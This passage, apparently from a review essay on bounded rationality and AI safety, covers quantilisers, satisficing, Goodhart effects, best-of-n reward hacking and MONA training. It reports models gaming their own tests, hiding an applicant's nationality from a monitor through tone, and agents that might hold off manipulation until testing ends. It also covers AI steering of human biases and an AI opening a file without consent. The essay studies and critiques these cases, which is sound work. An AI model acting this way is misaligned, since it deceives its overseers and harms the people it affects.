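*Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) explicitly draws on Gigerenzer's programme. Its simulated household robot receives vague requests such as "put a fruit on the table" and must work out which object the user means. It first rules out objects that cannot fit the request, such as an orange that is already on the table. It then scores the rest by how well they suit the situation, how recently the user mentioned them and how well they match the user's habits. If the best candidate is not clearly ahead, the robot can ask the user.

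For example, a user who has just had a book put on the table says "Could you switch on…" and the rest is inaudible. The lamp scores 0.42, the television 0.24 and the microwave 0.19. The robot needs a lead of 25% to act without asking, and the lamp's score is more than 70% above the television's, so the robot turns on the lamp.

Fu and Sridharan tested the robot on 3,000 vague commands in a home with 66 objects, based on five people's descriptions of their routines. The table shows how often each method chose the right object when it had to choose.

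| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full system | 62.7% |
| Without first removing impossible objects | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.1, with the same history and impossible objects removed | 35.9% |
| Without the user's history | 26.4% |
| With history recorded by type of object | 25.7% |
| With another user's history | 16.0% |

When allowed to ask, the full system asked questions about 27% of the commands, and GPT-5.1 asked about 46%. In the last row of the table, a model of the wrong person was worse than none, which is consistent with Chan and colleagues' warning.

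It is less clear that simple heuristics produced the gain. Fu and Sridharan call their scoring rule "weighted tallying", but it multiplies each cue by a learned weight, which makes it the kind of weighted sum that heuristics are usually compared with. The version that recorded history by type of object used the same rule and did worse than GPT-5.1. Most of the gain came from describing objects by combinations of shared properties, such as being sweet and crisp, so that the robot could use a user's habit of eating peaches to help guess that they want an apricot. The test also suited the system, because the researchers gave each user consistent preferences that differed from other users'. Preferences in real households are less orderly. GPT-5.1 was also no longer among the strongest language models by August 2026.

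### Giving advice that people use well

People may accept bad advice from an AI or reject good advice. Explaining the advice doesn't necessarily help, because people often skip the explanation and use a quick rule about when to trust the AI.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design had them choose first, then let them revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. Another delayed the suggestion, and a third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also larger for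 people who enjoy effortful thinking, so those who most needed help may have benefited less.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied how decision time affects anchoring. In their first experiment, people who had more time were less likely to stay with a wrong AI prediction. Because extra time slows the work, the researchers designed a rule that gives people more time when the AI is less confident. Adding 30 seconds to each of 100 cases would take 50 minutes, but adding it only to the 20 least certain cases would take 10. In a second experiment, the rule improved joint decisions when the AI was both unsure and wrong, provided people also learned why they had more time. The rule cannot protect people from errors the AI makes with high confidence.

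Language models can be wrong in fluent, persuasive prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT. For one group, they planted errors in the advice on half of the cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, but that group scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those given sound advice.

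Doctors can also make too little use of a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues found that 50 doctors scored about the same with GPT-4 (76%) as with their usual resources (74%), while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with their usual resources. A pause before each answer might have helped the doctors in Qazi's trial but not those in Goh's. An interface therefore needs to account for whether its users rely on the model too much or too little, which may change as the model improves.

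#### Do people decide better with transparent rules?

Advocates of simple heuristics would avoid part of this problem by giving people a rule they can follow themselves. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call a model transparent to a group if its members can understand, memorise, teach and apply it. By this definition, a model of an epidemic may be transparent to researchers but not to everyone else. Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue that people affected by decisions about health or justice have a right to know the reasons for them. They also warn that users who don't understand a forecast may adjust it for something it already includes. A shop manager, for instance, might add extra holiday sales to a forecast that already allowed for the holiday.

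Someone can accept the argument about rights without believing that transparency improves decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, tested that belief with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two facts or eight. Its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow them more closely. People who saw either formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them from unusual features of the apartment.

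In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (2021), Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder had a computer find efficient strategies for three kinds of planning problem and turn them into flowcharts. People given the flowcharts made better decisions, and in one comparison the flowcharts worked better than practice with feedback. The problems were artificial ones for which a computer could find a good strategy. The experiments support transparency as a way to teach people a sound rule, but they don't show that people will notice an unsound one.

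A memorable rule is also easy to evade. A thief who learns that a bank blocks unfamiliar payments above $500 can charge $499. The bank could keep the threshold secret, but then its customers could no longer predict or check its decisions.

### Using a bias against the person who has it

The model that helps the student with the essay could also help a company sell subscriptions. Suppose cancelling takes 3 units of effort today and saves a fee worth 5 units tomorrow. The student discounts the fee to 2.5, so they let the subscription renew, and may do the same every month. A company that has estimated this discounting can make cancelling just tedious enough for the student to put it off.

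Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) demonstrated this kind of steering in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a network to predict how people choose between two options after wins and losses, then trained a second program to influence those choices by deciding when each option would give a reward. The program had to give both options the same number of rewards, so checking the totals alone would not have revealed the steering. People still chose the option it favoured about 70% of the time. One of its methods was to place the other option's rewards in rounds where people were unlikely to choose it, so they would probably miss them.

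Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that casinos, addictive apps and political campaigns already exploit cognitive biases, and they want to move "from manipulation to collaboration". But some of their research questions could serve either purpose. They ask whether AI systems could learn to place decoys, which are poor options added to make another look better. They also ask whether AI could get users to accept explanations by exploiting people's fondness for things they helped to make, a method that would work equally well for false explanations.

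The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation of this kind since February 2025. The ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A small monthly fee may not count as significant harm, even if millions of people pay it.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a broader test, under which a system may be manipulating people if it pushes them into situations where they choose badly by their own standards. The subscription would fail this test if the student really wanted to cancel. The company can reply that the student must have liked the service because they renewed every month, and no one could disprove this from the record of renewals alone.

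## Would limits on optimisation make an AI system safer?

A highly skilled system may achieve the goal it was given without achieving what its designer wanted. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It circled in one place to hit the same bonus repeatedly and never finished the race. A less skilful program might not have found this trick, so some safety researchers want to limit how hard a system optimises. Unlike limits that save computation, these would be worth having even with unlimited computing power.

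### Why the highest score misleads

Goodhart's effect is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people or programs select for high values of it. The option with the highest score on a flawed measure tends to be one where the measure is badly wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

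Suppose a program generates plans at random, a checker scores them, and the program picks the one with the highest score. Out of every 1,000 plans, 999 are worth between 0 and 10 points, and the checker scores them correctly. The other exploits a fault in the checker, which gives it 100 points although its true value is −50.

| Plans compared | Chance of picking a harmful plan | Average true value |
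|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −27.9 |

A short search helps because it finds better ordinary plans, but a long search usually finds a plan with a false score. The program's average score then keeps rising while the true value collapses.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under common assumptions, the true value either keeps moving in one direction as the search gets longer or reverses exactly once. They call the rise and fall "inevitable", but their theorem also allows steady improvement. Which pattern occurs depends on where the measure is wrong.

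*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's effect, which tend to appear in turn as optimisation gets stronger. At first, the option with the highest score has merely been lucky. Next, the program raises the score without affecting what it was supposed to track. Then the program reaches extreme options, for which the usual link between score and value no longer holds. Finally, some agent manipulates the score on purpose. Such an agent has a reason to wait until testing is over, so tests with weak optimisation may give no warning.

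### Is "good enough" safe?

Satisficing, which means accepting a result that is good enough, seems like an obvious way to make an AI system safer. A program that tries to earn as much as possible on the stock market might cause a crash, regardless of the damage. A program that only has to earn $10,000 can stop long before that.

But the target rules out only plans that earn too little. A plan to crash the market would qualify if it earned $10,000. A satisficer takes the first plan that meets its standard, so its safety depends on the order in which it considers plans. People tend to think of ordinary plans first, but a program may not. And if the program tries to make reaching the target as likely as possible, it is maximising again, this time the probability of success.

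The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary *New paper* (2015) adds that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because a maximiser would be very good at reaching the target.

Developers have applied satisficing to language models in a more limited way. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping a harmlessness score above a threshold. The score runs from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless, so there seemed little reason to raise the score further. On a measure of helpfulness, the method beat an earlier one that combines the goals in a weighted sum by 22.3%. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) applies a similar threshold while a model is still reasoning, because maximising safety could make the answers too cautious.

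These thresholds are useful for balancing several goals, but they don't remove Goodhart's effect. GPT-4 still rated up to a tenth of the answers above the threshold as harmful. A program that looks for the most helpful answer above the threshold could pick harmful answers more often than random selection would, although the method reduces this risk by penalising large departures from the original model.

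### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantiliser chooses an action in four steps:

1. Start from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what a competent person might do and how often.
2. Rank the actions by their estimated value.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the distribution.
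4. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to its original probability.

With *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser draws from the top 1% of what the person might do. With *q* = 1, it imitates the person. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser, but only among actions the person might take.

The advantage of this rule is that it limits harm that nobody has thought to measure. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantiliser. The actions that remain after step 3 have a total probability of *q*, so the quantiliser has to divide their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. All other actions get a probability of 0. Therefore

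*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Multiplying both sides by the harm *H*(*a*) that each action does, which is never negative, and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under *D*

Suppose that one in a million of a person's actions would cause a disaster. With *q* = 0.01, the probability of disaster rises to at most one in 10,000, and reaches that only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous.

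The bound also limits the risk, raised as an objection to satisficers, that the system will build a maximiser. If people very rarely do this, a quantiliser that draws from their actions will rarely do it either. Carey points out that a more familiar compromise, maximising the estimated value minus a penalty for unusual actions, has no comparable guarantee. This method still chooses a single action, and if a million actions are equally likely in the trusted distribution, choosing one for certain makes it a million times as likely as before.

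#### What the bound needs

The bound is useful only if the trusted distribution gives disasters a very low probability. *Embedded Agency* compares a quantiliser to someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, but raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A program could learn one from records of human behaviour, but the probabilities of rare actions are the hardest to estimate. If the learned distribution gives the disaster a probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the bound with *q* = 0.01 rises from one in 10,000 to one in 10.

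The program also has to make few draws. Over 10,000 independent draws, a risk of one in 10,000 adds up to a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1% for the person. Plans with many steps are worse, because a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth at each of six steps can make the whole sequence up to a million times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Ranking complete plans would avoid this, but a program that must react to events often can't plan that far ahead.

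Carey also points out that the bound applies to harm alone, not to harm minus benefits. Suppose half of the trusted actions do 100 units of unmeasured harm and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured good, for an average effect of zero. If the harmful half ranks higher, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 does 100 units of net harm on average. If unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has a guarantee.

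The designer gives up the best plans in return for the bound. If no person would think of a cure for a disease, a quantiliser that draws from human actions won't find it. It also won't avoid behaviour that is common among successful people. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisation in its formal treatment of why many decision rules tend to seek power. If the trusted distribution contains many plans that work by gathering money and influence, the top 1% may be mostly those plans.

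Carey tested quantilisers in three simple simulations in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score was how far it leaned forward. A program that maximised the score made the robot lean until it fell over. Quantilisers did better on the real goal than maximisers in all three simulations. With *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, and that guarantee limits the damage without ensuring a gain.

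### Artificial stupidity

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose limiting an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad human-like abilities, so that it stays at or below the level of an average person. Video game designers already do something similar when they make computer opponents miss their first shot so that the player has a chance to react.

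Some proposed limits concern hardware. Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the machine could then hold most of the English Wikipedia, which took up about 12 gigabytes when compressed. They would also slow the machine's access to memory and make it take longer to decide when it has more options, as people do. The storage limit is much looser than it looks, because a language model with 10 billion parameters needs only 5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

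Other limits are human biases. Trazzi and Yampolskiy list 14 that might make an AGI safer, including these:

- The planning fallacy, or underestimating how long things take, would stop it from successfully planning a takeover.
- Functional fixedness, or seeing only the usual use of an object, would stop it from using things maliciously.
- Confirmation bias would strengthen its belief that helping people is useful.
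- Omission bias and status quo bias would make it prefer inaction.
- The spotlight effect, or overestimating how many people are watching, would make it behave the same way when unsupervised.

They offer no experiments. The biases on this list would restrain a machine only by accident. The planning fallacy would spoil a plan to evacuate a building as readily as a plan for a takeover. It might even encourage a takeover, because the machine would underestimate how long one would take. Confirmation bias protects whichever belief came first, good or bad, and it kept simulated agents favouring the wrong arm of a bandit. A machine with omission bias might not report a gas leak. Denying a machine access to equipment is a more direct way to stop it misusing that equipment, and is easier to check.

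Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that some of these biases can lead to irrational behaviour and call for caution in using them. They also admit that their approach assumes an AGI modelled on the brain, that such a constrained machine may not be capable of general intelligence, and that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from the design. Limiting a machine to human-level ability doesn't make it safe if its owner can run a million copies. A full description of the limits of human thinking would also be extremely hard to write, and they argue that it is at least as hard as building a machine that can pass for human in conversation.

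Competition is a further problem. If two companies sell similar assistants and one removes the delays and biases, its product will be faster and make fewer mistakes, and customers will prefer it. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) describes artificial stupidity as a matter for regulation. Regulation would bind all the competitors, but their products would still be slower and make more mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, predicts that weakening optimisation uniformly would reduce performance too much to justify the gain in safety. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans.

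### Milder optimisation in trained models

Most experiments on weaker optimisation use best-of-*n* selection. A model generates *n* candidates, a second program scores them, and the system uses the one with the highest score. The system can choose an action only if at least one of the *n* draws produced it, so the action's probability is at most *n* times its probability in the original model. With *n* = 100, this bound is the same as for a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01.

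Khalaf and colleagues tested a softer version on small language models, which makes higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen but doesn't always pick the top one. When the scores were misleading for only the top 5% of answers, the best soft setting gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary selection once there were about 50 candidates or more. But finding that setting required a sample of answers with true scores. Developers can get these when a better but more expensive judge exists, but not when nobody can judge the answers reliably, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) suggests another remedy, in which the system is pessimistic about unfamiliar answers.

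*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested both kinds of selection on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to complete tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, without breaking safety rules. A checker simulated each candidate movement and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers then added errors to the checker. For each error, the table compares always taking the highest-scoring of 75 candidates with the soft setting the researchers highlight for that error.

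| Error in the checker | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft | Violations, top score | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its runs safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. Choosing the top score therefore helped a little on average, even with a faulty checker. A perfect checker helped much more, reducing violations to 4.5%. The harm was concentrated in particular tasks. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% to 80% as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 50, but this result comes from ten runs per setting in a task the researchers chose to show the effect.

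Soft selection brought a modest further gain. Each figure in the table is based on 600 runs, so a difference of 4 points could be partly due to chance. The best setting also differed between errors, and the researchers identified it using the same tasks for which they report results. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of selection.

Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter safety filter that rejects every movement the checker predicts to be unsafe, but it did not solve the problem. On the same saved decisions, the number of unsafe movements that passed the filter rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Searching more candidates finds more movements that the checker wrongly predicts to be safe, and no rule based only on the checker's predictions can remove them.

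#### Short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead training rewards a model for planning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that maximise the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. With MONA, it maximises only

immediate reward + overseer's approval of the action

The overseer, a person or another model, judges whether the action looks useful for the future. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer.

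In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA produced better programs, though the measured score was lower.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances critically. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this.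 The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

Short-sightedness is a bias in people, and it led the student in the earlier example to put off an essay until the last day. Designers use it here to remove the reward for setting up a trick in one step and benefiting from it in a later one. This makes it a more targeted limit than a general list of human failings. It doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected test answers.

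MONA can also rule out good plans that an overseer wouldn't approve. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise better monitoring first. The method also depends on the overseer judging plans by how they look beforehand. When the researchers based approval on simulated outcomes instead, the model went back to using nationality. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines the open question of how far approval can depend on outcomes before the protection disappears.

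### Rules as cheap substitutes for agreement

Proposals for resource-rational alignment use heuristics differently. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the idea that an AI should do what everyone affected would agree to in a fair negotiation. Since negotiating every decision would take too long, the AI should usually follow simple rules and simulate a negotiation only when a case is unusual and the stakes are high. It would choose the method *m* that maximises

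E[product of everyone's gains from the result of *m* − cost of using *m*]

The formula needs an added condition that nobody loses. If two people each lose 3 units, the product of their "gains" is 9.

Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 stories about AI agents that could break a rule, measuring effort by the number of tokens in the answers. Telling the models to follow rules took little effort and worked well on the easy half of the stories but poorly on the hard half. Telling them to simulate a negotiation gave nearly perfect results but used the most tokens. Models that first chose between the two methods fell between them on both accuracy and effort, and the smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most.

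The accuracy figures are less informative than they seem. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves by asking what would benefit everyone, and in the negotiation prompt they asked the models to work out the same thing. In all 120 hard stories, the correct answer was to break the rule. In one, the answer counted as correct is for an AI research assistant to open a colleague's file without permission. The assistant needs the file for a $1 million grant application, the colleague is unreachable, and a mistake in the folder's settings makes the file accessible.

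A careful human assistant might do the same. But the AI is only estimating whether the colleague would consent, and pressure to win the grant gives it a reason to estimate too generously, which is Goodhart's effect again. The prompt also told the models to assume that their answer would not necessarily set a precedent. If thousands of copies of an assistant reason the same way, each answer is in effect a policy. If they open 1,000 such files and misjudge the owner's wishes 5% of the time, they will open 50 people's files against their will. A rule that the AI may not set aside by its own reasoning would prevent this, but some grants would be lost.
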